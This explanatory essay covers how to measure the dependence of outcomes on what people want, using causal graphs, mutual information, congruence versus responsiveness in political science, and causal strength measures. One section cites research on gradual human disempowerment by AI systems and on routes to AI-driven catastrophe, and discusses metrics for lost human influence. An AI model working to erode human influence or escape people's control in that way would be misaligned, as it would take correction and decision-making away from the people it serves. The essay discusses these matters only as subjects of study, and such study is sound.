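# Measuring how strongly and how finely outcomes depend on what people want

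## What is being measured when outcomes are said to depend on preferences

What people want influences which laws pass, which goods firms make and the state of the world, though the influence is much stronger in some institutions than in others. Political scientists study this influence when they ask whether policy follows public opinion, and economists when they ask whether production follows demand. It also concerns AI safety researchers, because AI systems increasingly prepare or make decisions that people used to make. In each case, researchers ask how an outcome variable depends on a preference variable. The values of the preference variable are the things a person or population might want. The outcome variable is whatever may depend on those wants, such as an enacted budget or a city's air pollution level.

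The claim that an outcome depends on preferences is partly about what would happen in situations that never occur. Integrated Inferences' *Causal Models*, a primer for social scientists, points out that even calling someone powerful or weak involves beliefs about how things would be under other conditions. Records of what the public wanted and what it got describe only the conditions that did occur. Measuring sensitivity, or how much the outcome would change if something changed the preferences, therefore requires a model of how the outcome comes about.

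### Observing a preference and setting it

The usual model is a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines "directly" to mean that changing X from outside changes the probabilities of Y's values even when every other variable in the graph is held fixed. For each variable, a rule gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The graph and these rules are enough to compute the result of any outside change.

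Suppose a town's public wants next year's budget to fund one of four options, which are road repairs, a park, a library and a bus line. Let P be the public's favourite and O the option that the council delivers. The simplest graph has one arrow, from P to O. But suppose residents and councillors also read a newspaper that campaigns for one of the four options each year. Call the newspaper's choice Z. If Z has arrows to both P and O, it is a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables move together even if neither affects the other.

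In an extreme case, residents and councillors both always adopt the newspaper's favourite option, and councillors ignore residents. Someone who checked the archives would find that the public got its favourite option every year, even though a change of mind among residents would never have changed the budget.

The notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl keeps the two situations apart. An intervention, written do(P = p), sets P to the value p from outside while the rest of the system keeps working as before. On the graph, it deletes every arrow that points into P and leaves the other arrows alone. Writing Pr for probability, the chance of outcome o after someone observes the preference p is

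Pr(o | p) = Σ_z Pr(z | p) × Pr(o | p, z),

and the chance of the same outcome after an intervention is

Pr(o | do(p)) = Σ_z Pr(z) × Pr(o | p, z).

The two formulas differ only in the weight they put on the newspaper's choice. An observer who sees that residents want a library can infer that the newspaper campaigned for one, so the first formula gives a probability of 1 that the council builds it. The second formula sets the residents' favourite to "library", which has no effect on the newspaper. If the newspaper's four possible campaigns are equally likely, this formula gives 1/4 whatever residents want.

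The archives alone could not have revealed this, because they include no year in which residents and the newspaper disagreed, and so no record of what councillors do in that case. Janzing and colleagues note that observational data cannot reveal the rules for such combinations, even to someone who already has the right graph. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe their field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and say it needs extra assumptions for that reason. The most common assumption is that there is no confounder. If the whole association between P and O comes from P's influence on O, observing P and setting P give the same probabilities for O.

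A real event has to meet strict conditions before it counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four. Applied to the town, they concern something like a team of canvassers who go from door to door in favour of the library:

- The canvassing alone must fix what residents want, overriding the newspaper and everything else.
- It must not reach the council by another route, for instance through donations to councillors.
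- Whatever led the canvassers to pick the library must not also sway the council by a separate path, as the closure of the town's only bookshop might.
- The council's other reasons for its choice must stay as they were.

Few real campaigns would meet the definition, but it is still useful because it does not require human action. One can ask what a country's budget would be if its people wanted something else, even though nobody can bring that change about cleanly.

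### What an arrow leaves open

We learn very little about the town from establishing that the arrow from P to O exists, because the arrow looks the same whether preferences shift one budget in a thousand or decide every budget. Janzing and colleagues observe that anyone who draws a causal graph must first decide how much detail to include, and that weak links may be included or left out depending on the precision required.

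Outcomes can depend strongly but coarsely on what people want. Suppose a town's residents might want a library, road repairs, a park or a bus line. One council might build a library whenever residents want one and repair the roads otherwise. Residents' wishes then have a large effect, but a change from wanting a park to wanting a bus line makes no difference. (Philosophers call the fineness of a cause's control its specificity.) Another council might respond to all four wishes, but unreliably, following its own taste in some years. A remedy for one of these defects may not help with the other.

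People's wishes can also influence large institutions by different routes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, describes two. People act explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions depend on human labour and thought. Officials can refuse an order, for example, and a state funded by taxes needs productive citizens. In the town, residents might affect the budget by voting, or through clerks who live there and want the same things as their neighbours. If software replaced the clerks, residents would lose the second route, even if elections continued as before.

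### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a common unit for dependence between variables whose values have no natural order, such as parks and libraries. Its starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(O) = −Σ Pr(o) log₂ Pr(o).

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. Four equally likely options have 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one is the case. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none.

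Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that disappear, on average, when someone learns another:

I(P; O) = H(O) − H(O | P).

The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about O that remains once P is known.

Assume from here on that the public's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four options, and that there is no newspaper or other confounder. If the council always delivers the favourite, H(O) is 2 bits and knowing P removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the council ignores residents, knowing P removes no uncertainty about O, so the mutual information is 0.

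Now let the council follow the public with probability 0.7 and otherwise pick each of the other three options with probability 0.1. Every option still comes up a quarter of the time, because 1/4 × 0.7 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.25, and so H(O) is still 2 bits. Once P is known, the four options have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives

H(O | P) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.360 + 0.997 = 1.357 bits.

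The mutual information is 2 − 1.357, or about 0.64 bits. It can be this low even though the council gives the public its favourite seven years out of ten, because a council that picked at random would do so one year in four. Knowing the public's wish also still leaves considerable doubt about what will happen, including which of the other three options the council will choose when it deviates.

Two cautions apply to this number. It does not register whether people get what they want. A council that always delivered the next option on the list, a park when residents want roads and a library when they want a park, would also score 2 bits. Its budget would depend on the public's wishes completely and never satisfy them. (The opposite case, in which outcomes match wishes without depending on them, is the one with the newspaper. Agreement of that kind, whatever produced it, goes by the name of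 congruence.)

The figure of 0.64 bits also doesn't show whether residents' wishes influence the budget. If we bring back the newspaper, and residents always adopt its favourite while the council follows the newspaper with probability 0.7, the table of wishes and budgets and the 0.64 bits stay exactly the same, although residents now have no influence. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) makes the general point that mutual information and related measures capture statistical dependence, and so cannot capture causal relationships.

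*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) shows how mutual information can mislead someone who is deciding what to change. In its example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising. Warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts. The number of people in shorts has about 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has about 0.41. A shop owner who went by these figures would try to get more people to wear shorts, which would not increase sales. The figures correctly describe what an observer could predict, but measuring control requires the probabilities that hold under interventions. In the town without a newspaper, the observational and interventional probabilities are the same, so the 0.64 bits there also measures influence.

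### Metrics of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting numbers of this sort. They argue that societies cannot respond to a gradual loss of human influence unless they can detect and quantify it, and they admit that this is hard, partly because many of the systems in question have no external reference point. They list candidate metrics for the economy, culture and the state. Sorted by what each one would measure, the list looks like this:

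| System | Candidate metric | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share and AI's share of GDP | Share of economic activity |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; scale of unsupervised AI spending | Amount of AI involvement |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Description of who holds resources |
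| Culture | Share of popular content that humans or AI systems create; prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | Amount of AI involvement |
| Culture | Ability of AI systems to move people emotionally, persuade them or create ideologies; influence of deployed systems on their users | Causal effect of AI on people |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Proxy for whether people can understand the law |
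| State | Role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security forces | Amount of AI involvement |
| State | Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes | Causal effect of people's actions on outcomes |

Several of the entries count only how much AI takes part, which doesn't determine how much influence the public has. If the town's council let an AI system draft every budget, and the system always chose the public's favourite, AI involvement would be total and the dependence on P would still be 2 bits. If a council of humans ignored the public, both would be zero. The counts are evidence of lost influence only if institutions that need less human labour and thought also respond less to human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that premise at length, and it may well be right, but it is a causal claim, and testing it requires a separate measure of responsiveness.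 A count of AI involvement can also be the same whether AI beneficially augments human abilities or displaces human influence, and they list how to tell these apart as an open research question.

The evaluations of persuasion and emotional influence measure how AI affects people's preferences, not how those preferences affect outcomes. If a town's residents took all their opinions from a chatbot and the council obeyed the residents, the budget would still depend fully on what residents wanted. If the councillors consulted the same chatbot, the chatbot would be a confounder like the newspaper. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, likewise distinguishes effects on individual users from the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

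Of these candidates, only the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes plainly concerns people's influence over results. It covers only part of the path from wishes to outcomes, because it starts from votes or consultations rather than the wishes behind them and omits the implicit route through taxpayers and officials.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent effective human agency as a single overall score between 0, for no meaningful agency, and 1, for strong influence. They call the score conceptual shorthand and say the scale is not calibrated. They also leave unresolved how influence is spread among people and which decisions remain open to challenge.

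The first step in turning the shorthand into a quantity would be to define the variables. For a town budget, it is fairly clear whose wishes count and over which options, but this is not clear for humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as an entity with no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and understands its control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Someone would have to decide what to use for P when no ballot lists the options.

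The ends of the scale also need to be defined. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) sets out four conditions for measuring power in a much smaller setting, where a single person takes advice from an AI. The measure must not rest on guesses about the person's goals. It must track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are. The AI's power must be exactly zero when its messages have no causal effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly when the person always complies. The measure must also yield a single figure for how much power the person has lost. The second condition and the zero point in the third carry over most easily to populations. A town's prosperity would not in itself raise its score, and a score of 0 would mean that no intervention on P changes the probabilities of O.

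Two scales can both give 0 to a council that ignores the public and 1 to a council that always obeys, yet disagree about the councils in between. The council that follows the public with probability 0.7 scores 0.64 of a possible 2 bits, or 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured by probability, it scores 0.6, because changing the public's favourite from some other option to the library raises the library's chance from 0.1 to 0.7. The council therefore looks mostly unresponsive on the first scale and mostly responsive on the second. Which scale is better depends on what somebody wants to know, and a reader told only that a council has an "agency of 0.6" could not tell which one was used.

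A score for the budget also wouldn't measure what happens to the procedure that produces it. Sienicki and Sienicki include in meaningful agency the practical ability to revise the arrangements that govern AI activity. Residents might get their favourite option every year from an AI system that they could no longer replace. The outcome variable would have to include how the town makes budgets, as well as the budgets themselves, to capture that loss.

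## When outcomes agree with preferences without depending on them

Suppose that 70% of the town's residents want road repairs every year, and that the council repairs the roads every year because its engineers like repairing roads. Congruence is 70% if we count residents and 100% if we count majorities. But sensitivity is zero, because the council would still repair the roads if every resident came to prefer spending on libraries. The engineers and the majority happen to want the same thing, with no newspaper or other confounder influencing both.

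A council that always obeyed the majority would produce the same budgets for as long as the majority wanted road repairs, so nobody could use records of residents' wishes and budgets to tell the two councils apart. The mutual information between wishes and budgets is also 0 bits for both councils, because the budget never changes and there is no uncertainty about it that knowing residents' wishes could reduce.

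Outcomes can also depend on preferences without agreeing with them, as with the council that always delivered the next option on the list. Similarly, a council might always spend $40 more per head on libraries than residents want. It spends $60 when they want $20, and $70 when they want $30. Each extra dollar residents want produces an extra dollar of spending, but spending never matches the amount they want.

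### Slope, intercept and distance

Political scientists often describe the relation between opinion and policy by fitting a line to data from many districts, states or years:

Y = α + βX + ε.

Here X is what people want, Y is what they get, and ε is the part of Y that the line does not explain. The intercept α is the value of Y on the line when X is zero. The slope β, or responsiveness coefficient, is the change in Y associated with a one-unit increase in X. It equals sensitivity only under causal assumptions, such as the absence of confounders. The distance between Y and X is a separate quantity, and researchers can calculate it only if they measure both on the same scale.

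Suppose that residents want to spend $20, $30 or $40 on the library, each in a third of years. Four councils might respond like this:

| Council's rule | Intercept | Slope | Average distance from residents' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spend $30 | 30 | 0 | $6.67 |
| Spend what residents want | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| Spend $40 more than residents want | 40 | 1 | $40 |
| Spend three times what residents want, minus $60 | −60 | 3 | $13.33 |

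The council that always spends $30 ignores residents, yet its spending is closer to what they want than that of two of the councils that respond to every change in residents' wishes. The council in the last row overreacts, spending nothing when residents want $20 and $60 when they want $40.

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X, τ is the standard deviation of ε, and ε is uncorrelated with X, then

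mean of (Y − X)² = (α + (β − 1)μ)² + (β − 1)²σ² + τ².

The first term is the gap between the average outcome and the average wish. The second comes from outcomes changing too little or too much when wishes change. If the average outcome matches the average wish, a slope of 2 leaves outcomes as far from wishes as a slope of 0. A higher responsiveness coefficient can therefore bring policy closer to opinion or move it further away.

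Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives an example with minimum wages. Two governments both have a minimum wage of $11. Citizens of the first want $10 and citizens of the second want $8, and then both groups come to want a dollar more. The first government does nothing, and its citizens now have the wage they want. The second raises its wage to $12, which is $3 more than its citizens want. The second government was fully responsive and the first did not respond at all, but the first government's wage is closer to what its citizens want.

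### Correlations between districts and their representatives

An early study of the subject, Miller and Stokes's *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), used correlations rather than slopes or distances. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two variables follow a straight line. Immediately after the 1958 election, Miller and Stokes's research centre interviewed the sitting member of the US House of Representatives, any opponent and a sample of constituents in each of 116 districts. Miller and Stokes then ranked members by their recorded votes and districts by their constituents' average attitudes. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.3 on social and economic welfare, −0.09 on American involvement abroad and 0.57 on civil rights.

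They read these figures as degrees of policy agreement, but noted that the opinions they compared were relative. A correlation of 1 would mean that the districts most in favour of welfare had the members most in favour of it. If every member then moved the same distance to the left, the correlation would still be 1.

The political scientist Christopher Achen raised objections to such correlations in two papers of 1977 and 1978. As Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013) explain in *Representation*, even a very strong correlation can't rule out that the whole legislature is more conservative or more liberal than the public. Achen proposed a regression model instead, and separated three properties that a correlation doesn't distinguish. Proximity concerns how far a representative stands from individual constituents, centrism how far from their average, and responsiveness how much representatives'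 positions vary with opinion across districts. Most later researchers used the regression slope. But Bartels and colleagues point out that a positive slope doesn't imply good representation either, because it also doesn't show how far policy is from opinion.

Correlations have the further drawback that they depend on how much districts differ from each other. In the regression model above, the correlation is

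βσ / √(β²σ² + τ²).

With a slope of 1 and τ equal to 1, the correlation is 0.71 if district opinion has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.29 if the standard deviation is 0.3, even though representatives follow the same rule in both cases. The high figure for civil rights might therefore partly reflect large differences of opinion between districts, rather than members paying closer attention to their constituents on that subject. The survey also sampled fewer than 2,000 constituents across the 116 districts, and the noise from such small samples weakens a correlation most where districts differ least.

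Miller and Stokes distinguished agreement from control. They argued that a district controls its member's votes only if those votes follow the member's own views or the member's beliefs about the district's views, and those views or beliefs correspond to what constituents think. Voters must also consider candidates' policy views when they vote. Otherwise, a member might agree with the district only because people from the same place tend to share its values. The condition about voters was the hardest to support with evidence. In contested districts, fewer than one constituent in five had read or heard anything about both candidates, and well over half had read or heard nothing about either.

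Miller and Stokes also tried to separate the two routes from opinion to votes. On civil rights, members' beliefs about district opinion had a correlation of 0.63 with actual district opinion, compared with 0.39 for members' own attitudes. Even on the least favourable assumption they considered, the route through these beliefs explained more than twice as much of the variation in votes as the routes through members' own attitudes. On social welfare, the route through members' own attitudes mattered more. Both results depend on the causal model they assumed.

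One of Miller and Stokes's comparisons comes closer to measuring sensitivity. On social welfare, the views of a district's majority had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the sitting member's votes and of −0.4 with the opponent's position, which they took from interviews because opponents had no voting record. Districts would apparently have got something quite different if they had chosen the other candidate. This suggests that the choice mattered for policy, though it doesn't show that voters chose on policy grounds.

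### Policy in the American states

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific policy, even after they controlled for other influences. Yet policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

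These two findings are compatible. Imagine ten states in which support for some policy is 48%, 51%, 54% and so on up to 75%, and each state adopts the policy only if support exceeds 65%. Opinion then completely determines policy. But in the five states where support lies between 51% and 63%, the majority wants the policy and doesn't get it, so congruence is 50%. A supermajority rule or a cautious legislature could have this effect. Lax and Phillips also report that policy was too responsive to ideology and party, a problem more like the overreacting council's, which left policy more polarised than the states' electorates. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven health and immigration policies, again found a deficit, though with some improvement.

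Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, measured congruence without fitting a line. He chose ten issues with two possible outcomes, such as whether to allow the death penalty, and used surveys to find which outcome the majority in each of the 50 states preferred. Where a state had too few respondents, he estimated opinion from the state's general ideology. Policy matched the majority's preference in 59% of the 500 cases. He compared this with the 50% expected if states made policy by flipping coins.

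But a coin flip is only one way policy can ignore opinion. On seven of the ten issues the majority was on the same side in every state, and across the 500 cases it took the conservative side 86% of the time. If all states had adopted the conservative option on every issue regardless of what residents wanted, congruence would have been 86%. If they had all adopted the liberal option, it would have been 14%. Sensitivity would have been zero in both cases. So although majorities got their way 59% of the time, the excess over 50% doesn't measure their influence.

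Differences between states offer somewhat better evidence that policy depends on what voters want. Congruence was 63.9% in states with the initiative, which lets citizens put their own proposals to a popular vote, and 54.1% in the others. After adjusting for other differences, Matsusaka found that policy was 18 to 19 percent more likely to match the majority where initiatives were available. Voters' greater influence is a natural explanation, since an initiative lets them change the law directly, but states that allow initiatives may also differ in ways he did not measure.

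All these figures depend heavily on the choice of issues. In Matsusaka's data, congruence ranged from 32% on term limits for legislators to 88% on same-sex marriage, so a different set of ten issues could easily have given a different total. He notes that his issues were unusually prominent and controversial, and that congruence is certainly higher on matters such as whether to fund the police, which pollsters rarely ask about. Including such matters would raise the overall rate but show little about influence, because nearly everyone in every state wants a police force. Overall rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies cover similar issues.

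### Legislators' votes on laws that went to the public

To test whether the slope predicts congruence in practice, researchers need to measure both for the same decisions. Matsusaka did this using referendums. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a popular vote on a law the legislature has just passed. He gathered 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws challenged this way in ten states, and compared each vote with the referendum result in the legislator's district.

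Legislators and their constituents were fairly well aligned. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. Across all the votes, each additional percentage point of support in a district went with a 1.08-point higher chance that its legislator voted yes.

He then calculated both quantities separately for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs. The slope explained almost none of the variation in congruence (R² = 0.006, where 1 would mean perfect prediction). North Dakota's senate in 2015 had the steepest slope, 6.71, but only 35.6% of its votes were congruent. California's senate in 1998 had a slope of −5.88, so legislators from more favourable districts were less likely to vote yes, but 75% of its votes were congruent.

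Some of this may be noise. Each pair rests on an average of about 64 votes, which is not many for estimating a slope. But the mismatch also appears when Matsusaka pools the votes into two large groups. On laws that the public went on to approve, 79.6% of legislators' votes were congruent and the slope was 2.69. On laws that the public repealed, only 48.8% were congruent, yet the slope was higher, at 3.20. (These slopes come from a regression that allows for differences in how readily each chamber supported each law, so they are not comparable with the 1.08.)

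The distinction between slope and intercept explains this result. Most voters rejected the repealed laws that the legislature had passed, so legislators' overall level of support was too high. Legislators from favourable districts could still be much more likely to support these laws than their colleagues were. Slope and congruence did agree in other comparisons. For example, lower and upper chambers had nearly identical congruence and similar slopes. The slope is therefore sometimes consistent with congruence, but it is not a reliable guide to it.

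The same votes also help explain how congruence comes about. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka looked at cases where a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district majority's view. Legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time. He found little sign that the prospect of re-election made them more congruent, and concluded that representation comes mainly from voters choosing like-minded candidates.

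If that is right, how sensitive votes are to opinion depends on which opinions change and when. Changing a district's mind about a single law after an election might have little effect on its legislator's vote, but changing its general outlook before the election might lead it to choose someone else, and so alter many votes. A referendum result measures opinion on one law, and can't separate the two effects. These 33 laws are also unusual because citizens' groups challenged every one of them, and Matsusaka points out that congruence is probably higher on ordinary laws.

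### Unequal agreement and unequal influence

The difference between congruence and influence matters especially when researchers compare groups of citizens. Suppose a town council always sides with richer residents on yes-or-no proposals, and poorer residents agree with the richer ones on eight proposals in ten. The richer group then gets its way every time and the poorer group 80% of the time. The poorer group has no influence on the council's decisions, even though its congruence is only 20 percentage points lower.

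A simple regression could miss this. If each group favours half of the proposals, the council adopts 80% of those that poorer residents favour and 20% of those they oppose. A researcher who studied only the poorer group would find a responsiveness coefficient of 0.6. Adding the other group's preferences to the regression would reduce that coefficient to 0.

Conversely, influence can be equal while congruence is very unequal. In the town where 70% of residents always want road repairs, majority rule would give every resident an equal vote, but the other 30% would never get what they want. Whether that is unfair is a question about majority rule, which equalising influence would not settle.

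Debates about American democracy are partly about whether policy depends on what citizens want or only agrees with it. Matsusaka cites the well-known finding by Gilens and Page (2014) that policy was more responsive to rich Americans than to poor ones. Later researchers re-examined that finding by comparing how often policy matched each group's wishes, and found that this congruence was about the same for both groups or slightly favoured the poor. Both results can be true if the two groups usually want the same things. Gilens and Page used the term "democracy by coincidence" for the possibility that ordinary citizens get what they want only because they agree with those who hold power.

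### When agreement is the right thing to want

People who live under a law have good reason to care whether it is the one they want, however it came about. Congruence directly measures whether legislators vote as their constituents would have voted, and the slope does not. Matsusaka defines representation as this agreement, and he is right to advise against using responsiveness as a substitute for congruence. He also asks what responsiveness is supposed to capture, if not this agreement. One good answer is influence, because under the right causal assumptions the slope estimates how much votes would change if opinion did. A slope can be useful for that purpose even if it doesn't measure whether constituents are satisfied.

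Congruence between outcomes and preferences can't measure dependence, because it leaves out what people would have got if they had wanted something else. Repeated agreement as wishes vary is better evidence than a single match, since a council that ignored residents would be unlikely to keep matching their wishes by chance. Even then, councillors and residents might both be taking their views from the same newspaper.

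How much congruence is desirable, and between whom, also depends on one's theory of democracy. In *Measuring representation*, Louwerse and Andeweg contrast two traditions. In the majoritarian one, policy should be what citizens would have chosen in a direct vote, so researchers should compare opinion with policy. In the liberal or consensual one, representatives should start with views like the public's, but may properly arrive at a different policy through deliberation. The congruence that matters is then between citizens and representatives at election time, and a later gap between opinion and policy is not necessarily a failure.

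In the second tradition, agreement on average is also not enough, because a parliament should reflect minority views too. Louwerse and Andeweg cite Dutch data from 1971 on the abortion views of three religious parties' voters and members of parliament. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average positions were close, at 3.76 for the voters and 3.57 for the members. But almost 45% of the voters placed themselves at one of the two extremes, and none of the members did.

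## Average causal effects and other measures of difference

The simplest way to measure what people would have got if they had wanted something else is to compare two interventions. The average causal effect is the difference in an outcome's expected value between two interventions on the cause. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the town funds a library, it is a difference between two probabilities:

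Pr(library | do(residents want a library)) − Pr(library | do(residents want roads)).

For a numerical outcome, such as dollars spent per head, it is a difference between two means:

E(Y | do(X = x₁)) − E(Y | do(X = x₀)).

The effect is called "average" because the expected value averages over everything the intervention does not change, such as the town's finances, the councillors' tastes and the party in power, which may all vary from year to year.

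For the council that follows the public with probability 0.7, switching the public's favourite from roads to a library raises the library's chance by 0.6, lowers the chance of road repairs by 0.6, and has no effect on the park or the bus line. These figures have to stay separate because the options have no natural order. If they were numbered from 1 to 4 and the average numbers compared, the result would depend on which option got which number.

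Numerical outcomes have meaningful averages, but Janzing and colleagues point out that a difference in means misses every other change in the outcome's distribution. Suppose a council spends exactly $30 per head on the library when residents want $30, but tosses a coin to choose between $10 and $50 when they want $40. Average spending is $30 either way, so the average causal effect is zero, even though residents' wishes determine whether the library can predict its budget.

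If preferences vary continuously, there is no obvious pair of interventions to compare. A common solution is to calculate how much expected spending rises for each extra dollar residents want, starting from each possible wish, and to average these slopes over the wishes residents actually have. Economists often express such slopes in percentages, as elasticities. When the relation is a straight line and there is no confounder, the average slope is the responsiveness coefficient. When the relation is curved, the average depends on which wishes residents have. For example, a council might spend what residents want up to a maximum of $30. If wishes are spread evenly between $20 and $40, the average slope is 0.5. If all wishes rise above $30, it falls to 0, even though the council's rule hasn't changed.

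### Difference, ratio and causal power

If p₁ is the chance of a library when residents want one and p₀ is the chance when they don't, we can compare the two by subtraction, p₁ − p₀, or by the ratio p₁/p₀. Another measure comes from the psychologist Patricia Cheng, who proposed in *From Covariation to Causation* (1997) that people infer causes from what they observe by trying to estimate a cause's power to produce its effect.

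Cheng's measure assumes that a library can come about in two independent ways. The council's own reasons produce one with probability p₀, and residents' wish for a library produces one with probability q. The chance that at least one of these happens is

p₁ = p₀ + q − p₀q,

and solving for q gives the causal power:

q = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

We can add two councils to the one above. An eager council funds a library 90% of the time when residents want one and 60% of the time when they want something else. A reluctant council funds a library 50% of the time when residents want one and 10% of the time when they want something else.

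| Council | p₁ | p₀ | Difference | Ratio | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the public with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Eager | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Reluctant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.44 |

Residents' wishes have a larger effect on the reluctant council than on the eager one when measured by the difference or the ratio, but a smaller effect when measured by causal power. This is because the eager council would build 60 libraries in 100 years anyway, so residents' wishes can matter only in the other 40 years, and they produce a library in 30 of those. With the reluctant council, they can matter in 90 years and produce a library in 40 of those.

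The ratio ranks the two councils in the opposite order if we use the chance that there is no library instead of the chance that there is one. Residents' wishes cut the chance of no library from 0.4 to 0.1 with the eager council, a factor of 4, and from 0.9 to 0.5 with the reluctant one, a factor of 1.8. The differences only change sign. Causal power is also based on a ratio of the chances of failure, since it equals 1 minus (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

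Causal power is useful for predicting what would happen elsewhere. Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) describe a set of studies in which a medicine's causal power stays constant while the difference it makes rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Similarly, if residents' wishes kept their power of 0.75 in a town whose council would otherwise fund a library one year in ten, they would raise the chance of funding from 0.1 to 0.775. If the difference of 0.3 carried over instead, the chance would rise to only 0.4.

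That prediction is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) shows that Cheng's theory tacitly models causes that promote an effect as a noisy-or gate, in which each cause may succeed or fail on its own and none interferes with another. Political causes often interfere with each other. Perhaps residents' wishes win over the eager council in all 40 years when it would not have built a library, but provoke it into refusing in 10 of the other 60. It then builds 40 + 50 = 90 libraries, exactly as before, and the calculated power is still 0.75, even though the wishes now succeed in all of those 40 years rather than three-quarters of them. The difference of 0.3 is still correct, because it doesn't depend on how the change comes about.

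Causal power is also undefined when p₀ is 1. Cheng recalls a doctor who tested her for food allergies by scratching her back and putting a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot, but she was allergic to the scratching itself, so the test revealed nothing about the foods. Likewise, if a council funds a library every year, its records can't show whether residents' wishes would have persuaded a less enthusiastic council. The average effect is still defined, and is zero, because no change in residents' wishes would alter what this council does.

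### Choosing a measure by its properties

Researchers have proposed other measures besides the three above. In *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011) surveyed proposals for causes and effects that each take two values, and tried to explain what each proposal measures. Some differ only in scale. For example, the statistician I. J. Good's measure, the logarithm of (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), always ranks promoting causes in the same order as Cheng's.

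In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2017) compared measures of causal strength by asking which properties a measure should have and proving which measures have them. He assumed throughout that causal strength depends only on the effect's probability under the cause and its probability under some alternative, and that it never decreases as the first probability rises or increases as the second rises. Adding either of two further conditions leads to the difference between these probabilities as the measure.

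One condition on combined effects applies when a cause makes an outcome more likely and a second, mutually exclusive outcome is added. The cause's strength for "one or the other" should be greater than its strength for the first outcome alone if it also makes the second more likely, and smaller if it makes the second less likely. Only differences satisfy this condition. In the town, a switch from roads to a library has an effect of 0.6 on the library and 0 on the park, so its effect on "a library or a park" is 0.6. Its effect on "a library or roads" is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

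Sprenger also argues that if a cause acts on its effect only through an intermediate step, the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose residents' wish for a library raises the chance that most councillors favour one from 0.2 to 0.8, and councillors' support raises the chance of funding from 0.1 to 0.6. The links have differences of 0.6 and 0.5. Residents' wishes raise the chance of funding from 0.2 to 0.5, a difference of 0.3, which is the product of the two. Causal power doesn't combine this way. The links have powers of 0.75 and 0.56, which multiply to 0.42, but the whole chain has a power of 0.375. The difference measure therefore has a practical advantage when preferences reach policy through representatives and officials, because one weak link is enough to show that the total effect is small.

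Sprenger objects to the ratio because adding an irrelevant event to the effect doesn't change the ratio. If a painkiller makes headache relief three times as likely and doesn't affect cholesterol, it also makes "headache relief and lower cholesterol" three times as likely. A doctor might conclude that it treats both. Adding the irrelevant event shrinks the difference in probability, as it should.

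He extends this objection to Cheng's measure, but it applies only to the version for causes that prevent an effect, which divides the fall in probability by p₀ and so is a ratio measure. The version for causes that promote an effect does shrink. For the council that follows the public with probability 0.7, the power of residents' wishes to produce a library is 0.67. Their power to produce both a library and a league win for the local football team, which wins half the time for unrelated reasons, is only (0.35 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.32.

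The size of the effect also depends on what is being compared. One could compare the library's chance when residents want it with its overall chance, which is 0.25 if all four wishes are equally common, giving an effect of 0.45. If residents came to want a library nine years in ten, the overall chance would rise to 0.64 and the effect would drop to 0.06, even though the council responded to them as before. Sprenger rejects this comparison for that reason and prefers to compare the presence of a cause with its absence.

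Sprenger concludes that the difference should be the default and that other choices need special justification. In the preprint, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2016), he had argued that no single measure can satisfy all natural constraints. Both positions are defensible, because the published one is explicitly limited to the question of how the effect would change if someone intervened on the cause. That is the right question for sensitivity to preferences, so the difference is a reasonable place to start.

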